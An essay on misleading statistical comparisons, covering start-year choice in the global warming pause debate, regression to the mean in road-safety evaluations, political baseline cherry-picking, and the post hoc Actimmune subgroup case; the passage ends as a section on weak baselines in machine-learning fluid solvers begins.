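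Slower surface warming has plausible physical causes. Beaulieu and colleagues cite studies that attribute it to changes in the Pacific Ocean and to outside influences on the climate, such as variations in sunlight and in the airborne particles that reflect it. The surface can warm more slowly for a decade even if the long-term effect of greenhouse gases doesn't change. Rahmstorf and colleagues agree that these causes are worth researching, but say that such research does not show that the underlying trend changed.

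The IPCC reported that 111 of 114 climate model simulations showed more warming in 1998–2012 than the HadCRUT4 temperature record did. Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to errors in the temperature data, outdated assumptions about outside influences on the climate, and the timing of El Niño and La Niña, which varies between simulations. After correcting for such problems, they found no clear disagreement between models and observations. Before those corrections, some statistical evidence of a gap existed between 2011 and 2013, so it was also reasonable for scientists to investigate on these grounds.

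In 2017 Iselin Medhaug and colleagues reviewed the debate and concluded that the answer depended "on the time period considered, the dataset, and the hypothesis tested", and that the opposing conclusions could be consistent with each other. Risbey and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The 'pause' unpacked*, replied that this sensitivity shows why claims about a pause need a meaningful definition. In a later review, they also rejected the idea that all the conclusions are equally valid, since some rely on incomplete tests and on data with known errors. That is a fair objection to studies that claimed a significant change, but surface warming was still slower than average in the early 2000s.

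David Whitehouse, in *How To Get Rid Of The Warming Pause*, a 2015 article on the Net Zero Watch website, defends the pause against Lewandowsky and colleagues. He agrees that 1998 is a bad year to start from, but says that it has always been irrelevant to the pause and that disagreement over the exact start year does not show that nothing happened. Both points have some force. By his count, eleven of the forty papers Lewandowsky and colleagues examined started in 2000, a cool La Niña year. A cool start makes the later trend steeper, so these papers can't have found slow warming merely by starting from a peak. Their period could still have been chosen because warming was slow in it, so Rahmstorf and colleagues' simulation is a better answer to these papers than a complaint about 1998.

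Whitehouse ends with a graph of the pause "minus the recent strong El Nino". Leaving out a hot spell at the end of a series lowers the trend, just as starting with one does. Removing the effects of El Niño can make sense, but an analyst who does so should treat every El Niño and La Niña the same way.

### Revised ocean temperatures

In 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at NOAA published an analysis in which the pause almost disappeared. With their corrections, the warming rate for 1998–2012 was little different from the rate for 1951–2012. Most of the argument was about ocean temperatures. Ships had once supplied nearly all the measurements, but automatic buoys were supplying a growing share. Buoys tend to give slightly cooler readings than ships, so the changeover made the ocean appear to warm less than it had.

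A correction that removes an awkward result deserves scrutiny, because researchers can select a dataset as easily as a start year. But Risbey and colleagues point out that scientists knew about the buoy problem before most of the pause papers appeared. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, reports that Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined the corrections more closely and confirmed NOAA's result. Fyfe and colleagues' objection to early baselines still applies to the comparison with 1951–2012, regardless of how good the temperature data are.

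The case against a pause does not depend on this revision. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes found a significant warming trend for 2000–2014 in three of their four datasets, including a NASA series without the new ocean corrections. The trend in the fourth, HadCRUT4, became significant with one more year of data.

### Has warming accelerated?

In most datasets, 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new temperature record, and by the end of 2016 some people had started to ask whether warming was speeding up rather than slowing down. Rahmstorf and colleagues applied the same tests and concluded that three record years in a row were not evidence of acceleration either.

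Temperatures have risen further since then. The hottest year on record is 2024, which averaged more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels (Tandon, 2026, *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*). 2025 was the third-warmest year in most datasets and the second-warmest in NASA's (Grant Foster, blogging as Tamino, 2026, *Global warming *has* accelerated*).

Beaulieu and colleagues looked for an acceleration in warming in data up to 2023 and did not find one. In HadCRUT, the most favourable date for a change was 2012. The fitted rate rose from 0.19 °C per decade before 2012 to 0.29 afterwards, an increase of 53%. But after allowing for natural variation and for the search over dates, the later rate would have had to reach 0.39 to be significant.

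Foster and Rahmstorf, who had both argued against the pause, reached a different answer in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026). The unadjusted temperatures still did not show a significant acceleration, even with 2024 included. They then subtracted their estimates of the effects of El Niño and La Niña, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun from each month's temperature, which made the series less noisy. In the adjusted data, the change-point test found an acceleration in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence in all five datasets. The warming rate after that was 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade, up from about 0.2.

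An analyst could also adjust the data because doing so gives the answer they want. But Foster and Rahmstorf report results with and without the adjustment, and they did not invent it to get this result, since they had used an earlier version in a 2011 paper that found no acceleration.

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, raises the more serious problem that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact, when nobody knows precisely how much warming El Niño caused in a given month. Some natural variation probably remains in the data, and the reported confidence does not allow for it. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that the adjustment is imperfect and may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024. Without those two years, the change is still significant at the 95% level in the NASA and NOAA data, but not in the other three datasets.

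The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Foster and Rahmstorf also fitted a smooth curve to the adjusted data, which gave a present warming rate of only 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade. They prefer the higher estimates because these agree better with trends over moving ten-year windows. Hausfather told Tandon that removing El Niño is "more of an art than a science", and he doubts that the rate is as high as 0.35. He and other scientists had put it at 0.27 for 2015–2024. The climate scientist Michael Mann rejects the claim of acceleration, saying that warming has continued at a roughly constant rate and that El Niño explains the recent peaks.

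Climate models give some support to the idea that warming has accelerated. Lenssen compared simulated trends for 2000–2012 and 2013–2025 and found that the average rose from 0.18 to 0.30 °C per decade. Individual simulations overlap a good deal, so a real acceleration of that size could be hard to detect in a single record of the Earth's temperature. A likely cause is the reduction in sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight and had been masking warming.

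Beaulieu welcomed the new study and found it reassuring that all five datasets agree, but she told Tandon that the acceleration may be temporary. Her 2024 paper describes how a smaller change could reach significance without more years of data. Researchers would need to get the date of the change independently, from satellite measurements or climate models, instead of searching the temperature record for it.

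## Connecticut's 1955 speeding crackdown: measuring from an extreme year

A government can end up measuring from an extreme year without choosing it, because that year is what made it act. People who measured global warming from 1998, by contrast, chose an unusually hot year after seeing the temperatures. In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for thirty days after a first offence, sixty days after a second and indefinitely after a third. Ribicoff appointed the local judges, and he threatened not to reappoint those who were lenient with speeders.

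Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, describe what followed. In the first half of 1956, the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, compared with 231 in the first half of 1955, and road deaths fell by 15%. After a bad late summer, the death toll at the beginning of September was 194, almost the same as the 195 a year earlier, and officials switched to other comparisons. They said that deaths had risen by 7% nationally, that people had driven 100 million more miles in Connecticut without more deaths, and that fatal accidents made up a smaller share of all accidents (the total number of accidents had gone up). The autumn was better, and the year ended with 284 deaths. Ribicoff went back to the plain yearly comparison, which gave 40 fewer deaths than in 1955, a fall of 12.3%, and called the programme "definitely worthwhile".

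### The longer series and the neighbouring states

Campbell and Ross plotted Connecticut's road deaths from 1951 to 1959. Deaths rose more than twice as much in 1955 as they fell in 1956, so 1954 must have had fewer than 244 deaths. With 1954 as the baseline instead of 1955, deaths were up more than 16% in 1956, the first year of the crackdown. The fall in 1956 was the largest of the period, but deaths had fallen by almost as much in 1952 and 1954 without any crackdown.

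Death rates also fell in 1956 in all four of Campbell and Ross's comparison states: New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Rhode Island's rate had jumped by a similar amount in 1955, and it then fell by more than Connecticut's. If the data had ended in 1956, the crackdown would look useless. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate climbed again while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states combined grew every year. A return to normal after one bad year can explain the drop in 1956 but is a poor explanation for a gap that was still widening in 1959.

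Campbell and Ross report that the statistician Gene Glass, using monthly data, found a fall in deaths that just missed the lenient significance threshold of p < 0.10. His most powerful test compared Connecticut with each of the four states and gave a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07 when only a fall counted as evidence of an effect. Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had fallen steadily but that there was "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was the cause. They add that the crackdown may have slowed drivers in neighbouring states, in which case the comparison understates its effect.

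### Why ordinary figures follow extreme ones

Francis Galton described regression to the mean in 1885, in a study of height. The adult children of very tall parents were taller than average, but only by about two thirds as much as their parents. This happens because an extreme measurement is usually extreme partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the other measurement. Nothing is pulling each generation towards the middle, since the parents of very tall people also tend to be closer to average height than their children are.

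Suppose X₁ and X₂ are measurements of the same thing in two years, with the same average μ and the same spread in both years. If ρ is the correlation between them and the relationship is a straight line, the expected second measurement, given the first, is

E[X₂ | X₁] = μ + ρ(X₁ − μ).

We should expect the second measurement to be as extreme as the first if ρ is 1, and to be average if ρ is 0, because the first measurement then doesn't help predict the second.

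If ten stretches of road each average 50 crashes a year, and the yearly figures vary by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the worst of the ten will have about 65 crashes in a given year. If the council puts up a sign there that has no effect, the expected figure for the next year is still 50, a fall of 24%. With a hundred roads, the worst would have about 75 crashes and the expected fall would be a third. If lasting differences between the roads accounted for half of the variance, ρ (the correlation between one year's figures and the next) would be 0.5, and the worst of ten would fall from 65 to about 58, or 12%. Reporting only the best of several AI models' scores on a single test exaggerates that model's performance in the same way.

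A state's average number of road deaths changes over time as traffic, cars and medicine change. Campbell and Ross note that in such a series the figures regress towards a trend line, which may be rising or falling.

### A year that provoked the policy and a year picked afterwards

Any year's figure can be split into an underlying level m and a chance part e. The change from a start year s to a later year t is then

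(m_t − m_s) + (e_t − e_s).

If nobody chose s because of its figure, e_s is zero on average, and the comparison is noisy but fair. Choosing s because deaths were high makes e_s positive on average, which exaggerates the later fall by that amount. The same formula applies whether a governor reacted to the high figure at the time or a press officer found it in a table ten years later. But the press officer can exaggerate the fall further by searching more years and also choosing a flattering end year.

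A plan made in advance helps against the press officer, but it would not have removed the bias from Ribicoff's comparison. He could have committed in December 1955 to comparing 1956 with 1955 and still got the full bias. The town council in the library example avoided this problem by choosing its baseline year before that year's figures existed, when the year was just as likely to turn out good as bad. Campbell and Ross similarly note that the effects of tornadoes and earthquakes are easier to measure because the earlier figures did not cause these events.

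### How much of the fall at British speed cameras was regression

From 2000, British police forces and local authorities installed speed cameras under a national programme. To qualify, a new site needed a minimum number of recent injury collisions, often counted in the same years the official evaluation later used as its baseline. *The effectiveness of speed cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviews that evaluation, including an appendix in which the researchers Mountain and Maher estimated the effect of regression to the mean at 216 urban sites. They calculated how many collisions to expect in the year to March 2004, first from the baseline years and the general trend alone, and then with an allowance for regression. The table converts their percentages so that the first expectation is always 100.

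| Cameras and collisions | Expected from baseline and trend | Expected after allowing for regression | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile, fatal and serious | 100 | 58.7 | 48.4 |
| Fixed, fatal and serious | 100 | 79.9 | 61.1 |
| Mobile, all injuries | 100 | 91.8 | 74.0 |
| Fixed, all injuries | 100 | 97.4 | 81.2 |

At the mobile sites, fatal and serious collisions were 51.6% below the baseline. Regression to the mean accounts for 41.3 of those 51.6 percentage points, or 80% of the fall, and the cameras account for the other 10.3. Without the cameras, there would still have been 58.7 fatal and serious collisions for every 100 in the baseline, so the cameras reduced them by 17.6%. Regression has a much smaller effect on injury collisions as a whole, probably because they are more common, so chance makes up a smaller part of each site's count.

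Allsop thinks these figures probably exaggerate regression to the mean. Mountain and Maher estimated how many collisions each camera site would normally have from ordinary roads with the same speed limits in six counties. But engineers and police officers had picked the camera sites partly for their history of speed-related collisions, so the sites may well have been more dangerous than ordinary roads even in a typical year. Allsop quotes an analyst who said that allowing for regression would be easy if someone could supply the right mean. The 216 sites were also unrepresentative, because two thirds of the fixed camera sites were in Staffordshire, where cameras seemed to have had unusually little effect.

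Older records allow a check without reference roads. Four camera partnerships that had figures for the three years before their baseline period recorded 757 deaths and serious injuries in those years and 910 in the baseline period, compared with the roughly 681 expected from the national trend. So about a quarter of the baseline figure was probably due to chance. Reducing the expected numbers for the whole national sample by a quarter lowers the estimated fall in deaths and serious injuries from 34.9% to 13.2% at urban mobile sites, and from 46.8% to 29.1% at urban fixed sites.

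Allsop also made an estimate from traffic speeds, which are less subject to chance than serious collisions. Deaths and serious injuries vary roughly with the cube of the average speed. Average speeds fell by about 3.5% at urban mobile sites and 16% at urban fixed ones, which on a typical road would mean 10% and 41% fewer deaths and serious injuries. Combining this with his other evidence, he judged that the cameras had probably reduced deaths and serious injuries by 15–30% at urban mobile sites and 35–40% at urban fixed sites. A simple comparison with the baseline years would have greatly overstated the effect of the mobile cameras.

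The correction varies a lot between places. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) describes an earlier study of 56 mobile camera sites in the Northumbria police area, where casualties fell by 32% but only 7% was due to the cameras. At 22 sites in North Yorkshire, casualties fell by 28%, of which 20% was due to the cameras.

### Longer series, control sites and empirical Bayes

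Campbell and Ross call their approach an *interrupted time series*: the analyst compares a whole run of figures before a known event with a whole run after it. In a simple version, the analyst fits

y(t) = α + βt + γD(t) + δ(t − t₀)D(t),

where t₀ is the date of the event and D is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The jump in level is γ and the change in slope is δ. The date comes from the event itself, whereas a change-point test has to search the data for one.

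Using more years of data reduces the influence of an extreme year only if the series is long enough. If an analyst fits a straight line to five yearly figures and extends it by a year, ten extra deaths in the fifth year raise the forecast by eight. With twenty yearly figures, ten extra deaths in the last year raise it by only two. Campbell and Ross had five years of figures from before the crackdown, so the record year inflated their forecast for 1956 considerably. Even so, the number of deaths in 1956 was not significantly below the forecast. An analyst can also leave out the year that provoked the policy.

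Control sites account for other changes that happened at the same time. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describe drink-driving laws that took effect in San Diego and Arizona in 1982. Road deaths fell there but showed no comparable shift in El Paso, where the law had not changed. To remove regression to the mean as well, a control needs to have had an equally bad year, as Rhode Island did in 1955; having the same weather and cars is not enough. The cleanest method would be to list the worst sites and choose at random which ones get cameras, so that regression affects both groups equally.

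When there are no such controls, road safety researchers often use an *empirical Bayes* estimate, as Mountain and Maher did. It replaces a site's count before the policy with a weighted average:

estimate = w × (expected count at similar sites) + (1 − w) × (count at this site).

This is Galton's regression with ρ = 1 − w. The weight w is large when similar sites differ little or when counts are so small that they mostly reflect chance.

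Newcastle University used this method for its newer study of North Yorkshire, which covers 49 mobile camera sites. On the A61 Leeds Road, there were 33 casualties in the five years before the camera and 7 in the five years after. The weighted average reduced the 33 to 31.9, and the local trend took off another 0.35. That left a reduction of about 25 due to the camera, with a 95% interval from 15 to 35. Across all the sites, casualties fell by 130, from 339 to 209, and the study attributes about 120 of that reduction to the cameras.

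That correction is surprisingly small, perhaps partly because the police chose some of the sites in response to residents' concerns rather than their casualty record, which left less regression to the mean to remove. However, many of the later five-year periods include 2020, when lockdowns kept drivers at home. The study took its trends from years before the cameras arrived, so they can't account for this, and it probably credits the cameras with some of the fall in casualties that the lockdowns caused.

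### Measuring from the pandemic

In his State of the Union address in March 2024, President Biden said, "We've already cut the federal deficit by over $1 trillion." Jacobson (2024) rated this half-true for PolitiFact in *Joe Biden's misleading claim about cutting the deficit*. The deficit was $1.7 trillion in 2023, and the change depends heavily on the starting year.

| Start year | Deficit in that year | Change to 2023 |
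|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.98 trillion | +73% |
| 2020 | $3.13 trillion | −46% |
| 2021 | $2.78 trillion | −39% |
| 2022 | $1.38 trillion | +23% |

Biden's figure is consistent with measuring from 2021, his first year in office. A president's first year would normally be a fair baseline, but 2021 was a pandemic year, and Biden's own relief law had added to the deficit. Some of the later fall was more predictable than regression to the mean, because the relief was designed to be temporary. Jacobson (2024) reports in *The deficit has fallen under Joe Biden* that the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, attributed more than 80% of the fall to shrinking or expiring relief.

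The White House replied that Biden deserved some credit for bringing the pandemic under control, partly through vaccination, and that laws such as the Inflation Reduction Act raised enough revenue to cover their costs. Helping to end the emergency may well have allowed the spending to stop sooner. The White House also cited the spending limits Biden signed in 2023, but those were supposed to save $1.5 trillion between 2024 and 2033, so they can't explain a fall that had already happened.

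A British comparison with the start of the pandemic was misleading because many of the same people were then counted in a different set of statistics. In March 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions announced a 383% rise in the number of people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, whom it considered too sick to look for work. Rob Kent-Smith of the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that most of them had moved from older benefits and that the real rise was 50%. Peter Schofield, writing for the department, accepted that the claim was misleading and removed the figure.

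President Trump's claim in January 2026 that he had cut the monthly trade deficit by 77% compared two extreme months. FactCheck.org's *Trump’s Selective Comparison Overstates Trade Deficit Decline* (2026) traces it to a fall from $128.8 billion in January 2025 to $29.2 billion in October. January's deficit was high because importers were stocking up before his tariffs, and October's was the lowest since 2009. In November the deficit nearly doubled, to $56.8 billion. The deficit for all of 2025 was $901.5 billion, only 0.2% less than in 2024, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Trade Deficit Narrowed Slightly in 2025, Ending the year at $902 Billion*.

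The White House did not confirm how Trump had arrived at 77%. When the full-year figures came out, its spokesman Kush Desai said instead that the deficit from April to December was 17% lower than in the same months of 2024 (Straight Arrow News, *Trade deficit hit $901.5 billion in 2025, one of largest gaps recorded*). This is better than comparing two single months, and it avoids the inflated starting point. But it leaves out the months when importers were filling their warehouses and keeps the months when they probably bought less because the warehouses were full.

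## The Actimmune press release: reporting the subgroup that did well

A drug trial's plan fixes how long doctors follow the patients, which leaves little room for choosing dates, but the company can still choose which patients to report on. In August 2002 the Californian biotechnology company InterMune announced that its drug Actimmune (interferon gamma-1b) "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients with Mild to Moderate Disease". The disease was idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs with no known cure. InterMune had counted the deaths correctly, but it chose the mild-to-moderate group after seeing the results.

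A jury later convicted the chief executive, W. Scott Harkonen, of fraud. The fullest account of what happened inside the company is the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013), filed in response to his appeal to the Supreme Court. It gives the prosecution's version, though much of it rests on testimony from InterMune's own staff and advisers.

### Three passes through the data

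The trial compared Actimmune with a placebo in 330 patients. Its primary endpoint, the main outcome named in the plan, was how long patients lived without their lungs getting worse. The plan also ranked ten secondary endpoints by clinical relevance. Survival came seventh, partly because the planners feared there would be too few deaths for a reliable analysis.

The primary endpoint gave p = 0.52, and all ten secondary endpoints also missed the 0.05 threshold. Survival still looked hopeful, with a death rate 41% lower on the drug than on placebo (p = 0.08), according to Ganesh Raghu and colleagues, who published the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004. Michael Crager, InterMune's chief biostatistician, suggested to Harkonen that the survival result might justify a new trial with survival as its primary endpoint. He also warned that nothing in the lung measurements suggested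 how the drug could be keeping people alive.

Crager then looked at the patients with relatively good lung function and found a bigger difference. Harkonen ordered a second analysis that split the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases. These terms had no agreed definitions, so InterMune chose the boundaries. Harkonen then had Crager merge the mild and moderate groups for a third analysis.

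| Patients | Deaths on Actimmune | Deaths on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 16 of 162 | 28 of 168 | 0.08 |
| Good lung function (first analysis) | 3 of 90 | 12 of 92 | 0.024 |
| Mild to moderate (third analysis) | 6 of 126 | 21 of 128 | 0.004 |
| Everyone else, the severe cases | 10 of 36 | 7 of 40 | about 0.3 |

The last row comes from subtracting the third analysis from the whole trial. Severely ill patients died more often on Actimmune than on placebo, which is odd if the drug prolongs life, although 17 deaths are too few to show that it did harm. (The Department of Justice describes the 92 patients in the first analysis as having worse lungs. They were almost certainly the placebo patients with good lungs.)

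According to testimony at the trial, Harkonen said Crager would "cut that data and slice it" until they got the results they were looking for. He also told Crager to send only some of the analyses to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, so that the company would not seem to be searching for a better result.

The press release disclosed that the trial had missed its primary endpoint. But it also reported a "statistically significant survival benefit" in mild to moderate disease, without mentioning that all ten secondary endpoints had failed or that InterMune had defined the subgroup afterwards. The trade press largely repeated the company's account. BioCentury's *Actimmune misses hurdle, but gains gold* (2002) reported that the drug had increased survival and that this might matter more to patients than the missed endpoint.

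The release also said that the data appeared to confirm an earlier Austrian study of 18 patients. CADTH, Canada's agency for assessing drugs, reports that estimated five-year survival in that study was 77.8% with Actimmune and 16.7% without, but that 16 of the 18 patients received the drug after the first year. The long-term figures therefore don't compare people who took Actimmune with people who never did.

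A few months after the announcement, BioWorld reported results for what appears to be the subgroup from Crager's first analysis, after three to five more months of follow-up. The reduction in deaths had shrunk from 74% to 36%, and the p-value had risen from 0.024 to 0.15.

### The larger trial

InterMune ran a new trial, INSPIRE, with survival as the primary endpoint. It admitted patients whose lung capacity was between 55% and 90% of normal, which excluded the most severe cases. According to BioWorld, the company assigned two patients to Actimmune for every one on placebo and planned to follow each for at least two years. An InterMune executive said the first trial had been too short to prove an effect on survival.

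On 5 March 2007, InterMune (2007) announced that it had stopped INSPIRE on the advice of the trial's independent monitoring committee. By then 115 of the 826 patients had died, and the survival figures had crossed a preset boundary for lack of benefit. FDAnews' *InterMune Discontinues Study of Actimmune for IPF* reported death rates of 14.5% on Actimmune and 12.7% on placebo. Talmadge King and colleagues, who published the trial in *The Lancet* in 2009, estimated that the drug raised the risk of death by 15%, with a 95% interval from a 23% reduction to a 71% increase. That range is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a 70% cut in deaths.

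INSPIRE was much bigger than the first trial, and this time InterMune chose which patients to study before anyone knew who would survive. Some regression to the mean was likely, because InterMune had picked the earlier subgroup for its good result.

### Can accurate numbers be fraud?

A grand jury indicted Harkonen in March 2008 for wire fraud and for misbranding the drug. In September 2009, after a six-week trial, the jury convicted him of wire fraud and acquitted him of misbranding. The government asked for ten years in prison, but the judge imposed three years of probation, with six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. The federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 4 March 2013, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case that December. Harkonen brought a second challenge, arguing that his lawyers had defended him badly, but it failed at the Supreme Court in November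 2018.

The number of deaths was never in dispute. Harkonen maintained that the government had punished him for a scientific conclusion on which reasonable people can disagree. After the verdict, two prominent statisticians, Steven Goodman and Donald Rubin, submitted statements on his behalf. According to Schachtman (2012), in *Multiplicity versus Duplicity*, they explained how widely experts differ over using p-values to judge cause and effect. Schachtman, a lawyer who sides with Harkonen, concedes that "demonstrate" was too strong a word for a result from a subgroup that nobody had specified in advance, but he thinks the government should have responded with criticism instead of a prosecution. Goodman, quoted by Grens in *Criminal Hype*, worried that if courts applied this standard to scientists, "a sizable proportion of them might be in jail today".

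Schachtman also accuses the government of contradicting itself. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano*, a Supreme Court case about undisclosed side effects, the government had argued that a result can be evidence of cause and effect without being statistically significant, and that this also holds for evidence that a drug works. That is statistically correct, and the p-value of 0.08 for survival in the whole trial was a reason to investigate further. But the press release relied on a p-value of 0.004, which is untrustworthy because of how InterMune found it, and relaxing the 0.05 threshold does not fix that.

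The Department of Justice replied that Harkonen's crime was hiding how he had obtained the result. It cited a 1948 ruling that an advertisement can mislead "although every sentence separately considered is literally true". The appeals court agreed that a genuine scientific debate can't be fraud, but held that Harkonen was not taking part in one. Zettler, in *U.S. v. Harkonen*, also distinguishes scientific debate from a chief executive presenting results in a way he seems to believe is misleading, to improve his company's profits. In a later Delaware ruling about who should pay the legal bills, *InterMune, Inc., and Roche Holdings, Inc. v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2023) quotes the trial judge as saying that it would have been "a very different case" if Harkonen had had good reasons from outside the trial to believe in the drug and had set them out in the release.

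The prosecution has the stronger argument on the facts of this case. The release forecast peak sales of $400–500 million a year. Harkonen let nobody with clinical or statistical training see a complete draft, and an FDA official had already told him that the survival data could not yield a meaningful p-value. Few researchers who report a lucky subgroup leave evidence like that, so Goodman's warning seems exaggerated, although he is right that the practice is common.

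The jury heard only one side of the statistics because the defence called no statistician. In a later post, Schachtman complains that the government had said it would call no experts on these questions, then let Thomas Fleming, the statistician who chaired the clinical trial's monitoring committee, testify at length about how to judge significance. A judge who reviewed the defence lawyers' decisions in 2015 found them reasonable. INSPIRE doesn't settle the legal question, because Harkonen could have misled people in 2002 even if the drug had later turned out to work.

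President Trump pardoned Harkonen on 19 January 2021. Harkonen had said in his application that he was innocent and wanted to end his FDA debarment because COVID-19 treatments were needed. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) described the offence as "a misleading caption in a press release" and mentioned his discovery of a kidney disease. According to the letter that came with the pardon, it was a sign of forgiveness and "does not indicate innocence". In a second ruling in the Delaware case, Cook (2024) ordered Harkonen to repay about $5.9 million that InterMune had spent settling with the insurers who had funded his defence.

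### Why one subgroup often looks better than another

Fleming told the jury that a marksman's hit means little until you know how many shots he took. InterMune's plan listed 19 endpoints. Suppose an analyst tests each one separately in men, women, older patients, younger patients, smokers, non-smokers, and patients with good or poor lung function. That makes 152 tests, and if the drug does nothing, about eight should still give p < 0.05.

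Subgroups are also small. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug's effect in all its patients has only a 63% chance of detecting the same effect in half of them. If the drug works equally well in both halves, the chance that one half gives a significant result and the other does not is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or 47%. So a result that is significant only in men does not show that the drug works in men but not in women.

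The right question is whether the two effects differ from each other by more than chance would explain. An *interaction test* answers it by dividing the difference between the effects by its standard error:

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(se₁² + se₂²).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the estimated effects in two separate groups of patients, and se₁ and se₂ are their standard errors. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to p < 0.05. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in men and 6 points in women, with a standard error of 4 in each group. The effect in men is significant (p = 0.01) and the effect in women is not (p = 0.13). But the interaction test gives

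z = (10 − 6) / √(4² + 4²) = 0.71,

with p = 0.48, so the trial provides hardly any evidence that the drug works differently in men and women.

It doesn't show that the effects are the same, either. When a trial is split in half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice that of the overall effect. So detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect itself.

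### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments reported in *The Lancet* in 1988. It had 17,187 patients, far more than most trials. The investigators found a clear overall benefit from aspirin, and then divided the patients by astrological sign. Over five weeks, 9.4% of all the patients on aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those on placebo.

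| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| All other signs | 654 (9.0%) | 868 (12.1%) |

Aspirin seemed to do slight harm to patients born under Gemini or Libra, while it cut the odds of death by 28% in everyone else, with p < 0.00001. The investigators published this analysis to show how unreliable such subgroup findings are. A more plausible subgroup finding had already misled some doctors. In 1978 a Canadian trial found that aspirin prevented strokes and deaths in men but not in women, and some doctors treated the sexes differently until larger datasets showed that women benefit too.

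People often cite the star signs as an example of what an interaction test would catch. In fact they pass it. The effect of a treatment on deaths can be measured by the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is zero for no effect and negative when the treatment saves lives. This is about 0.091 for Gemini and Libra, with a standard error of 0.123, and −0.327 for the other signs, with a standard error of 0.055. Therefore

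z = (0.091 + 0.327) / √(0.123² + 0.055²) = 3.1,

and p is about 0.002. The test assumes that someone chose Gemini and Libra without looking at the deaths. Twelve signs can form 66 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair would differ this much from the rest could be as high as 12%. It would be higher still if the investigators had also been willing to report a single sign, or three.

For Actimmune, the log odds ratio is −1.37 (standard error 0.48) in the mild-to-moderate group and 0.60 (standard error 0.56) in the severe group. The difference gives z = −2.7 and p of about 0.008, so InterMune could also have announced a significant interaction. That p-value would have needed the same correction for the search, but nobody can calculate the correction here because there is no list of the boundaries and groupings that Harkonen would have accepted.

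### When to believe a subgroup

Ignoring subgroups would also harm patients, because some treatments work only in certain people. In a 2009 trial, Tony Mok and colleagues compared the lung cancer drug gefitinib with chemotherapy. Gefitinib blocks a protein called EGFR, which some tumours carry in a mutated, overactive form. The risk that the cancer would progress or the patient would die was 52% lower on gefitinib than on chemotherapy among patients with the mutation, but nearly three times as high on gefitinib as on chemotherapy among patients without it. An average over all patients would have been a poor guide for either group. An interaction test on the published figures gives a z of about 8, which no plausible amount of searching through subgroups could produce by chance.

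Most claims are far less clear than that. In 2020 Stefan Schandelmaier and colleagues published ICEMAN, an instrument for judging how credible a claimed difference between subgroups is. For a single trial it asks five questions:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? (The most favourable answer requires p ≤ 0.005.)
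4. Did the researchers test only a few possible differences, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the subgroups depend on a continuous measurement, such as lung capacity, did the researchers avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

The answers lead to an overall rating from very low to high, and two clear failures usually keep it at low or very low. The gefitinib result does well because the drug's mechanism gave a reason to expect the difference. The Actimmune subgroup does fairly well on the third question because its p-value was 0.008, but it clearly fails the first and the last. InterMune had not predicted that the drug would save only patients with less severe disease, and it chose the cut-offs while looking for a good result. A reader of the press release could not have known this, because the answers depend on the trial's plan and on what the company did with the data.

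Researchers seldom try to confirm subgroup claims, and the few attempts have not supported them. Joshua Wallach and colleagues (2017) examined 117 claims in the abstracts of 64 randomised trials. Only 46 had support from a significant interaction test. They found later attempts to confirm only five of those 46, and none of the attempts found a significant interaction. Five is too few to estimate how many published subgroup effects are real, and some of the other 41 claims may be true.

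## Machine learning for fluid equations: beating a weak baseline

InterMune's trial plan specified a placebo as the comparison for Actimmune. By contrast, researchers who invent a computing method usually choose the baseline themselves, and often run it too. If the new method wins, the reason may be that it is good or that the baseline was weak.

This has been a particular problem in fluid simulation. Engineers and physicists predict how air flows around a wing, or how plasma moves in a fusion reactor, by solving *partial differential equations*, which link a quantity's change over time to its change across space. The best known are the Navier–Stokes equations for ordinary liquids and gases. Exact solutions are rare, so a program called a solver divides space into a grid and time into short steps, then approximates the solution at each point and step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer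 but takes longer to compute.

A neural network can learn to imitate the solver from the results of many runs, and then predict the answer for a new case. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Zongyi Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the most cited networks of this kind and described it as up to a thousand times faster than traditional solvers.

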